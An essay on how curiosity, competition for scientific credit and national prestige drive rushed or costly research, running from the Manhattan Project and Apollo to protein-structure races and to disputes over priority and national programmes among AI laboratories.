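Problems that look solvable absorb researchers' attention. A physicist can make progress on a calculation in a day and know whether it is right, but may never get a clear answer about whether the world should have the weapon. Researchers can also treat a danger as a puzzle. When physicists on the bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, they began calculating whether it could. Hinton's remark that AI researchers pursue "little goals" describes the same kind of absorption.

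Large projects also divide the work, so someone who purifies plutonium or calculates how a shock wave travels can truthfully say that the decision to bomb a city belongs to someone else. Robert Serber, a theorist at Los Alamos, took a similar view on principle. Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies* places him among scientists who hold that research should be done for its own sake and that others must deal with its consequences. Secrecy made it even harder to take responsibility. Security officers had forbidden Rotblat to explain why he was leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife and had no reason to ask whether they should leave too.

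Waiting until after the test also reduced the physicists' influence. Before the test, the army needed them, so a large group threatening to leave would have had some power, but leaving meant giving up K, the chance to find out whether the bomb would work. Afterwards they had their answer and could object without losing it, but the army had a working bomb. Curious people therefore find it easiest to follow their consciences when doing so can achieve least. Many scientists did speak up after the war, and founded groups such as the Federation of American Scientists and, in Britain, the Atomic Scientists Association, which Rotblat helped to start.

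### Hinton and the prospect of discovery

When people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records a conversation at a Royal Society conference in London that year between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

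Hinton gave this answer instead of several that would have sounded better, which makes it stronger evidence of curiosity than most of what AI researchers say about themselves. But it is only one researcher's answer, and he also told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070, which must have made the danger easier to set aside.

By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton had changed his mind. He used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but he "does not say that anymore", according to *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes more of the same article, explains why. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but he no longer did. He left Google and began to warn the public. Fortune (2026) reported in June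 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

Hinton had expected serious harm in 2015 but carried on until the danger seemed much closer and much larger. This suggests that evidence of risk can sway curious people, but in his case it came late. The neural networks he had worked on for decades had already succeeded, and other people were building on them. As Oppenheimer described, the argument about the work came after the technical success. Leaving Google could not undo the discovery, and MIT Sloan quotes Hinton wishing that he had "a nice, simple solution" to offer.

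### War, duty and momentum

A historian could explain the bomb project almost without mentioning curiosity. The United States was still fighting Japan when it found that Germany had no serious bomb project, and anyone who believed that the bomb would end the war sooner had a strong reason to stay. Groves was also thinking about the Soviets. By the end of 1944 the army had spent years on the project, and Rotblat himself wrote that nobody would expect Groves to end it as soon as Germany was defeated. He blamed war more than science for distorting people's judgement. Moral ideas, he wrote, "seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts", and he could not promise that he would behave differently if it happened again.

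The history of the hydrogen bomb further supports this explanation. Truman gave his order soon after the Soviet test, and after physicists such as Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had lobbied against the committee's advice. The design was still poor then, and a good one didn't appear until 1951, about a year later. If technical sweetness had been driving the programme, the big push should have come after the good design. Fear of a rival was enough to start the work, and the better design then made it harder to oppose.

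War and rivalry probably explain why both programmes existed and why governments kept paying for them. Curiosity explains only why those governments so easily kept scientists who had doubts. It matters most when the official reason for the work has weakened, as it had at Los Alamos by the end of 1944, because scientists who also want to know the answer have less cause to notice that the reason has gone.

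Many AI researchers say they build frontier AI because somebody else will if they don't, which is much like the original reason for working at Los Alamos. Rotblat could act on the news from Strasbourg because he had joined to counter a German bomb, and there turned out not to be one. A researcher who wants to build frontier AI before a rival does could do the same only if they know what news about the rival would make them stop.

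## How competition for scientific credit speeds work and lowers its quality

Rivals also hurry scientists in peacetime, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In a priority race, several teams pursue the same result to get that credit. The sociologist Robert Merton's *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) is the classic account of why science works this way. Economists have since measured how these races affect the work.

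### Why the first finder gets the credit

Merton started from how often scientists quarrel over who was first, as Newton did with Leibniz over calculus. He attributed these quarrels more to the rules of science than to scientists' characters, because modest scientists quarrelled too and bystanders with nothing to gain joined in. Science prizes original additions to shared knowledge, and scientists who publish a finding give up control over its use. Their property rights are "whittled down to just this one", other people's recognition that they found it.

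Society benefits from this arrangement. Companies are reluctant to fund basic research because competitors can use the results for free, but scientists will work very hard at it for credit and, as Stephan pointed out, have to publish to claim that credit.

Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) modelled the problem he described mathematically and tested the model on half a century of protein research.

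### A model of the rush

In a model of this competition, two scientists have the same idea and work on it in secret. Each decides how much to invest in getting started, which in protein research can mean months of trying to grow a crystal. The more they invest, the more likely they are to succeed at this step. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing.

The project's potential, P, is the acclaim that a perfect version would bring. (In the rule for going ahead, P stood for prestige.) Its quality after m months of work, Q(m), rises towards 1, but each month adds less than the one before. The finished work is worth P × Q(m). The first scientist to publish receives θ₁ times the value of their version, and the second receives θ₂ times the value of theirs, where θ₂ is smaller than θ₁. Both prefer their rewards sooner, so they discount future rewards at a rate r.

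A scientist with no rival chooses m to make e^(−rm)PQ(m) as large as possible. The best choice satisfies

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r

The left side is how fast the work improves with more time, as a proportion of its current quality. The scientist publishes when that rate falls to r, the rate at which waiting shrinks the reward.

Now add a possible rival, who has started with probability g. The scientist does not know when, only that the rival is equally likely to have started at any time within D months before or after their own start. Each month of delay now also raises the chance of coming second. In an appendix, Hill and Stein show that if both scientists reason in the same way, the best m satisfies

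Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(θ₁ − θ₂) / (D[2θ₁ − g(θ₁ − θ₂)])

The extra term is positive, so both scientists publish while their work is still improving quickly. The term grows if a rival is more likely, if the winner takes more of the credit, or if the two started close together. It disappears if θ₁ equals θ₂. Someone who would be just as happy to read the answer in a rival's paper therefore has no reason to hurry, so this is a model of prestige rather than curiosity.

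The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. Suppose Q(m) = m/(m + 5), with m in months, and r is 1% a month. Then Q′/Q is 5/[m(m + 5)], and a scientist working alone publishes after 20 months, with a quality of 0.80. Now suppose there is a seven-in-eight chance of a rival, the loser gets half as much credit as the winner for equally good work, and D is 12 months. The extra term is then 0.0233, which lowers the best m to 10 months and quality to 0.67.

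The table shows one scientist's prospects in this example. The reward is a fraction of what a perfect, immediate result with no rival would earn. The chance of finishing first includes the one-in-eight chance that the rival never started.

| Scientist's months | Rival's months | Chance of finishing first | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 56% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 20 | 93% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 0.39 |
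| 10 | 10 | 56% | 0.47 |

The two scientists would do better if they both took 20 months. But each gains by taking 10 months instead, whatever the other does, so an agreement to go slowly would be hard to keep.

The project's potential, P, affects m only through g. Scientists invest more in starting an important project, which raises g for everybody. In the example, the best m would be almost 13 months if the chance of a rival were only one in two. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will do their hastiest work on the questions they consider most important.

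### Half a century of protein structures

Hill and Stein tested this prediction with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. To find a protein's shape, a scientist usually grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model can make the result more accurate. Hill and Stein analyzed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

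They measured each part of the model. For potential, they predicted how often other papers would cite a structure in its first three years, using only what a scientist could know beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They counted a project as part of a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a nearly identical structure by the time the first team's became public. For time, they used the gap between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

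Quality is hard to measure in most sciences, but the archive provides scores for it. Hill and Stein combined three: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

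### Is it haste or difficulty?

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Allowing for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts difficulty, reduced the estimated loss of quality by only about a tenth. Careless scientists might also prefer glamorous projects, but the same laboratory heads produced worse structures when the protein was more important. (The time saved was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.)

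Scientists who had less reason to race provide a better test. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural genomics groups have solved protein structures to fill gaps in the archive and make later work easier. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too, so any extra loss of quality in the other laboratories is more likely to come from competition.

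Hill and Stein found such a loss. The two kinds of laboratory did about equally good work on unimportant proteins. As a protein's potential rose, quality fell in both, but much faster in the ordinary laboratories. The structural genomics groups also spent longer on the more important proteins, while the ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. After subtracting the pattern in the structural genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months. The 0.4 figure is a better estimate of the effect of racing than 0.7, which is the whole quality gap between important and unimportant proteins.

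The subtraction assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance in the same way for both kinds of laboratory. That isn't certain, because the structural genomics groups had bigger teams and chose smaller, less studied proteins. If these groups also cared somewhat about credit, though, 0.4 is too low.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that does not depend on that assumption. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and varied the details at random. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% among those who expected to publish in a middling journal. In a second scenario, those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, while those told not to expect one said 17. Those expecting a rival also said they would take slightly fewer precautions. They scored 3.4% lower on an index of six, with larger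 drops for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. More than 8,000 scientists, mostly in other fields, gave broadly similar answers.

Scientists would cut a third of the time but hardly any of the checks, which is odd. They may have planned to work longer hours, or been reluctant to admit to carelessness, even anonymously. The archive's quality scores are better evidence on this point because they measure the work itself.

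### What the rush costs

Rushing does little harm when the next team can easily improve the result. An ornithologist who publishes a survey of 350 bird species can add more later without repeating the first 350. But improving a protein structure usually requires new crystals and new X-ray data, so the second team has to repeat almost all the work. Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. That delay matters for drug design, where chemists need accurate structures.

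Hill and Stein estimate that laboratories have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion on improvements since 1971, assuming each repeated structure cost about $120,000. Different assumptions about the price widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The highest figures count every repeated structure, including those no better than the original, so the lower half of the range is more believable. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

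These figures do not account for the benefits of speed, which can be large. Scientists worked out the shape of the coronavirus's spike protein very quickly in 2020, and vaccine developers used it. Waiting for a more perfect structure would have been foolish. But haste can also damage work that is hard to repair. In its coronavirus vaccine trial, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, a mistake that Hill and Stein think probably came from extreme time pressure. Correcting it would have meant recruiting new volunteers and starting again.

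### Losing costs less than scientists think

The pressure to rush depends on how much a team expects to lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this in 1,611 races from the same archive in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. The archive keeps a new structure secret for some months after a team deposits it, so Hill and Stein could find teams that had finished without knowing that a rival had finished too.

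The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, mostly because they appeared in less prestigious journals. The winners therefore got about 56% of the citations and the losers 44%. There was no gap when the two structures became public within a month of each other, but the gap reached 50% when the delay was eight months. Reputation sometimes mattered more than speed. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, it still got only 46% of the citations.

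Scientists expect losing a race to be much more damaging, and much more likely, than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected 59% fewer citations if a rival beat them. They put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, but records from the field's archive suggest it is 3%, or 8% for projects as promising as the one in the survey.

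In the invented example above, a scientist who believed that losing the race would take away 59% of the credit would publish after about 9 months, while one who knew the real figure was 21% would wait about 14 months. If the model is right, telling scientists the real figure would make some of them more careful.

These numbers may somewhat overstate how mistaken the scientists are. The archive contains only projects that teams finished or nearly finished, so it misses people who gave up when a rival published. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers received 34% fewer, so a young researcher with one big project has good reason to fear losing.

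In the early days of structural biology, a team that had crystallised a protein could announce it, and by custom other teams left them alone to finish. The team could then work without rushing to beat a rival, at a stage when extra time improves the work. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, nobody could enforce the custom any more, and it broke down.

### Priority contests among AI laboratories

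In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind quarrelled over who could announce a result first. Both had models that reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Only Google DeepMind had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model had solved five of the six problems perfectly, and that the Olympiad's coordinators had graded the answers by the standards they use for students. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without official grading and announced its result on Saturday 19 July, two days before Google DeepMind.

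Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited to announce its results because the Olympiad's board had asked all AI laboratories to do so. The board wanted experts to verify the results first and the students to receive "the acclamation they deserved", he said in remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, his researchers criticised OpenAI for announcing early and for going without official grading.

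Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also places the announcement just after the ceremony. But Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports that an Olympiad coordinator disputed this, and that Google DeepMind brought its own announcement forward in response to OpenAI's. A third company, Harmonic, kept to the original date of 28 July.

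The companies clearly rushed only the publicity. Both models had already taken the test, so a few days could not have changed how well they did or how safe they were. OpenAI announced its result without the Olympiad's official grading, and said that three former medallists had graded its proofs instead. But it had never entered the contest, so haste may not be the reason. The episode is better evidence of how much the companies wanted to be first than of haste lowering the quality of their work. Going by Hill and Stein's data, a two-day lead would have brought no extra citations, though it may bring a lot more press coverage.

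The AI-generated mathematics of autumn 2026 was far more important, and again there is little sign that haste made it worse. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

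Checking by computer weakens the link between speed and error, because a hurried proof that passes is as correct as a slow one. Haste can still make a proof harder for people to understand. If Alpöge did hurry the first version, its flaw was its length. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked it by computer. Fixing a hurried protein structure, by contrast, takes years. Nobody has shown that the companies were racing each other to any particular theorem, so these releases may not have been priority races.

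A clearer dispute over credit followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) also reports that he claims to have described the pattern first.

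The Copenhagen team had shared their work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

Anthropic announced the system before anyone knew its function, which was still unknown in early October. A laboratory in no hurry might have worked out the function before announcing. But publishing early also lets others investigate, and there is no evidence that Anthropic knew it had a rival. The dispute could still make other scientists hurry. Those who fear that an AI company will reach their result first have a higher g in the model, and a reason to publish sooner or to keep their data away from the company's AI.

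### Safety and the commercial explanation

No study has measured how much racing for credit reduces the safety of AI systems. Hill and Stein measured how well models of proteins fit data, which is very different from measuring whether an AI system is dangerous. Racing should lower quality wherever care takes time and the first to finish gets much more than the second, and both conditions seem to hold in frontier AI.

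Competition for credit could do more harm in AI than in protein research, for two reasons. First, anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, but outsiders often cannot tell how carefully a company has tested a model. Testing that nobody sees earns no credit, so a developer who wants only credit has little reason to do it, even without a rival. Second, scientists can replace a poor protein structure with a better one, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

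Commercial rivalry also leads to faster, lower-quality work. The equations in Hill and Stein's model stay the same if competitors divide revenue instead of credit, and the model resembles older ones of companies racing for patents. A company that cuts testing short because a competitor is about to launch could want customers, fame or both. Even an Olympiad medal, which earns nothing directly, may help to attract investors and staff.

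Hill and Stein could identify the effect of competition because the structural genomics groups did the same work with less to gain from being first. Frontier AI has no obvious comparison group. Even a laboratory with no interest in racing would help separate the desire for prestige from the fear of losing customers only if it lacked just one of those motives. The distinction matters for policy because sharing credit more evenly between winners and losers would slow a laboratory that wants prestige but have very little effect on one that fears losing customers.

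## How national prestige drives costly technology programmes

Governments also compete to be first, and they have far more money to spend. National prestige is a country's standing with other countries and its own citizens. The political scientist Lilach Gilady argues in *The Price of Prestige* that countries buy some things because they are expensive, just as people buy luxuries. Economists call these Veblen goods, and demand for them rises with the price even when cheaper substitutes are available. Gilady's examples include flashy space programmes, weapons a country neither needs nor can maintain, and foreign aid that does little for its recipients. When Donald Trump announced a new military branch for space in 2018, he said it would be "great for the psyche of our country", according to a review of Gilady's book from the Independent Institute.

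High rank can be useful to a country as well as pleasant. Smaller countries may side with whichever power looks likely to win, and a leader may gain votes from a national triumph. But rank is relative, which makes it wasteful to pursue. Suppose two countries each spend $10 billion a year on space, and the world ranks them by the difference in what they spend. Both could cut spending to $5 billion without changing their rank, but a country that cut alone would fall behind, so both keep spending.

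A few signs suggest that a government is seeking prestige rather than security or wealth. It spends on visible projects even when less visible ones would be more useful. It cares a great deal about being first, whereas a country that needs a vaccine or a power station gets most of the benefit even if other countries get there first. It also carries on when the practical case is weak, and may lose interest once it has won. None of these signs is conclusive, because a nuclear deterrent has to be visible to work, being first can bring a military advantage, and officials may persist with a bad project to avoid embarrassment.

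### Why France built a bomb and Sweden did not

Nuclear weapons are a hard case for a theory of prestige because security is an obvious reason to want them. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, nonetheless called the security explanation "dangerously inadequate" and proposed two others alongside it.

In Sagan's security model, a country facing a nuclear-armed rival either builds its own bomb or finds an ally that has one. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the country, such as scientists who want funds, officers who want a role and politicians who want votes. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb because they think a great or modern country should have one. Sagan compares weapons to flags, airlines and Olympic teams. Governments created Air Malawi and Royal Nepal Airlines because they thought a modern country should have an airline, not because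 the airlines were a cheap way to travel.

France's nuclear weapons programme may have been driven by prestige. The usual account is that France needed its own bomb because it faced a Soviet threat and couldn't be sure the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris. Supporters of this account point to the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. But French ministers had started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the crisis. Britain also had to withdraw, even though it already had the bomb.

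Sagan also asks why, if fear of the Soviet Union led France to build the bomb, Sweden, Italy, Norway, West Germany and several other capable countries did not build one. This comparison is weaker for West Germany, which had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, than for Sweden, which had no alliance to rely on. France differed from its neighbours in having recently lost its standing as a great power, and its first five-year plan for atomic energy aimed to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years. When a strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?"

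South Africa's nuclear weapons programme shows how scientific and national prestige can combine. The country's nuclear and mining industries championed the work partly to raise their standing among scientists abroad. South African scientists said they originally wanted explosives for mining. The research began in 1971, and engineers had tested a scale model by May 1974, before Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. President F.W. de Klerk said in 1993 that the country had built its six bombs to deter a Soviet threat, especially after the Cuban troops arrived. However, the first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which is hard to explain if the purpose was to deter an invasion.

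Governments can also have domestic reasons for such programmes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China's first test. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, later denied that domestic concerns had influenced the decision, but admitted that the test "would have been useful for elections".

Farago (2025) replies to Sagan in *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* that politics and norms matter, but that security concerns shape them. That is surely true of many programmes, since voters care more about national strength when they feel threatened. The argument also makes the security explanation harder to disprove, because almost any evidence of pride can be attributed to security concerns. France would probably not have built a bomb in a peaceful Europe, but its neighbours faced much the same danger, so danger alone cannot explain why France acted differently.

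### Apollo, a contest chosen because it could be won

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later President John F. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, for a survey of the American space programme. In *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked whether the country could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, or whether some other project promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about cost, rocket fuels and whether people were working 24 hours a day, but not about what any of the projects would be good for.

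Johnson answered within eight days, telling Kennedy in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) that the Soviets were ahead "in world prestige". He wrote that other countries would tend to align with whichever power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by feats in space. The Soviets already had a rocket that could lift a crewed laboratory, so they would probably launch one first. But neither side could yet send people to the Moon, and with a strong effort the United States might do it first, by 1966 or 1967. Johnson also noted that the country already led in satellites for weather, communications and navigation. Kennedy chose the Moon in May, when Americans had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight.

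Eighteen months later, Kennedy recorded a meeting about whether to give NASA about $400 million more to keep the landing on schedule. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* is unusually good evidence of a leader's motives, because he was arguing with his own officials and most of them did not know they were being recorded. James Webb, who ran NASA, told him that the Moon landing was only one of the agency's top priorities. Kennedy said it had to be the top priority. He said that coming second to the Moon would be nice, "but it's like being second any time", and that weather and communications satellites were "all desirable, but they can wait".

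Webb wanted the country to aim for "preeminence in space" more generally. Kennedy replied that the government had been claiming preeminence for five years and that nobody believed it because the Soviets had the bigger rocket. He brought up a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford University that was supposed to be the best in the world, but could not remember its name. "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" he said.

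Kennedy also told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space". Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* explains that he was referring mainly to space science rather than the programme as a whole. Even so, he thought only the hope of beating the Soviet Union, which he said had "made this a test of the system", could justify such spending.

Kennedy did mention defence, and Webb suggested that John Glenn's orbital flight might have strengthened Kennedy's position in the previous month's Cuban missile crisis. They may have believed that prestige would make the country safer, as Johnson had argued. But to start spending the extra money before Congress approved it, Kennedy would have had to declare it necessary for national security, and his budget director, David Bell, doubted that he could.

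NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* says that in late 1962 there was no solid evidence of a Soviet programme to land people on the Moon. The Soviets had not yet committed to one, and did not think the Americans were serious about theirs. They committed in 1964, so the American programme may have helped create the competition that justified it.

The deadline affected the engineering as well. In 1963 a new manager, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He cut the planned uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V Moon rocket from six to three, and NASA eventually flew only two, a risk that proved successful. A fire on the launch pad in January 1967, which killed three astronauts, still delayed the programme by more than a year. According to NASA, more money could not have solved the lunar lander's technical problems, so it would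 not have brought the landing forward.

### After the race

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.8% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966. It then fell to 2.3% in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, and to just under 1% by 1975. The Apollo project cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*.

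Much of this fall came before the Moon landing, so the United States losing interest after it had won can't fully explain it. Spending on Apollo peaked three years before the landing, which is normal for a big engineering project because design and construction cost more than the flights. A recording released by the JFK Library (2011) shows that Kennedy was worried about waning public support in September 1963.

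The way Apollo ended is better evidence of its purpose. After six landings, the official budget proposal in 1973 stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. NASA hoped for lunar bases and a mission to Mars, but got only a reduced space shuttle. If exploration had been the main purpose, six short visits would hardly have been enough. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, writes that the country funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, whereas Artemis, the current American plan to return to the Moon, should cost about $105 billion by the same stage.

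### From a board game to national plans

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced about $860 million for AI research over five years. According to Mark Zastrow's report in *Nature*, President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. AlphaGo posed no threat to South Korea's army or exports, and scientists had known for years that AI was useful. The public defeat seems to have moved ministers faster than military and economic concerns or AI's known usefulness had.

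Go began in China, where more than 280 million people watched the AI program AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in 2016, according to the investor Kai-Fu Lee in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. In May 2017 a newer version beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then the best in the world. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

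The AlphaGo matches probably mattered less to China's national AI plan than the timing suggests, because Chinese officials and engineers had been preparing a national programme before Ke Jie lost. The plan also fails one of the tests for prestige, since it covers factories, hospitals, courts and defence, and most of that work would not attract a public audience. It sets a target of 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry. The aim of leading the world by a fixed date is a bid for status, but the programme looks much more like industrial policy than Apollo did.

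American officials have used the language of the space race more openly. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI plan of July 2025, compares the contest directly with the space race and says that the winner will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In January 2026 the Pentagon followed with a strategy for military dominance in AI.

The government paid for Apollo, but private companies pay for most of the American AI effort. A president who talks about winning is therefore not choosing to spend 4% of the federal budget on it, so the talk is much weaker evidence of a prestige motive than Kennedy's spending was. A company that wants fewer rules can also argue that rules would help China, so Sagan's domestic politics model could explain some of the talk about racing even if nobody cares much about national glory.

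### National models and who uses them

Smaller countries have also built their own models, and it is easier to compare the purpose of these with the result. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, began releasing its open-weight Falcon models in 2023. Falcon topped a well-known public ranking of open models that year, and the institute advertised this widely. In 2024 the emirate's research council promised $300 million for a foundation to support open models, with the stated aims of sharing AI widely and making the United Arab Emirates a leader in it. The institute reports tens of millions of downloads, although some of these may be from people who tried the model only once. The Emirates turned to American companies for computing on the largest scale, and in 2025 agreed to host a huge data centre for OpenAI. Falcon fits the tests for prestige fairly well,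 since it was highly visible and its makers cared about its rank.

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national models, with about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) in support. It wanted independence from foreign AI, models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, and a place among the top three AI powers. In January 2026 the organisers dropped the team from Naver, the country's biggest search company, because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Excluding Naver was not necessary for a secure supply, because nobody can take back open weights once a company has downloaded them. The organisers may have worried about hidden flaws or wanted Korean engineers to learn to build every part, but pride in a wholly Korean model is an equally plausible motive. South Koreans, meanwhile, were keen users of American AI, and OpenAI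 said in 2025 that only the United States had more paying ChatGPT subscribers.

Prestige seems to have mattered less in Switzerland's Apertus, a model released in September 2025 by two public universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its makers did not try to beat the best commercial models, as a country seeking glory probably would have. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, and covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies would support. The wider research programme had a grant of about 20 million francs and time on a public supercomputer. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses that want to keep their data in the country, though it remains a niche product.

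### The case for security and independence

A government can want its own AI for reasons other than prestige. If hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on a few foreign models, the companies that own them can raise prices, and those companies' governments can cut off access. US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China gave Chinese officials a practical reason to want domestic suppliers. Frontier AI also has clear uses in war and espionage, unlike a crewed Moon landing. DeepSeek's founder may be expressing pride when he says that China should originate ideas rather than copy them, but a country that originates ideas is also harder for others to pressure.

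This explanation probably accounts for most spending by large countries. It works less well for a small country that builds a weaker model and keeps buying a stronger one, unless the aim is to train engineers or to have a fallback.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China's government was racing the United States to build AI more capable than people. Its policies emphasised using AI throughout the economy. He thinks American companies and officials promoted the story of a race partly because it helps them resist regulation, and that the story could become true if China's leaders believe it and respond. He and Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race makes countries less willing to cooperate, even if no one is racing.

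His critics can answer that intentions change and that Chinese laboratories have openly said they want to build such systems. A government also cannot wait for certainty about a rival's secret programmes. But Apollo gives his argument some support, because Kennedy was spending billions to beat a Soviet landing programme that did not yet exist. Nobody can use a Moon landing against another country, though. If frontier AI gives its owner a large military advantage, a frightened government may still think it prudent to race a rival that has not started.

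### Sharing the glory

Kennedy looked for a way out of the race he had started. Ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, he suggested a joint mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at a summit in Vienna. NASA records that Khrushchev was not interested, and that he was no more enthusiastic when Kennedy repeated the offer at the United Nations in September 1963. The Soviets were ahead in 1961, so they would have lost some prestige by sharing the credit.

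A joint mission finally took place in July 1975, when an American Apollo craft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. Engineers from the two countries had designed a docking mechanism that let either craft take the active role, so neither country had to accept the passive one. By then both governments wanted better relations. Apollo–Soyuz shows that rivals can enjoy a shared triumph, but it did not stop a race, because the Americans had already won the race to the Moon.

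CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better precedent for preventing a race. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, when none of them could easily have matched American laboratories alone. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each can claim a share of every discovery. The United States, which could afford its own collider, began building one, but Congress later cancelled it. Countries seem most willing to share prestige when they could not have won it alone. That makes a joint AI project more attractive to Europe's smaller countries than to the United States or China.

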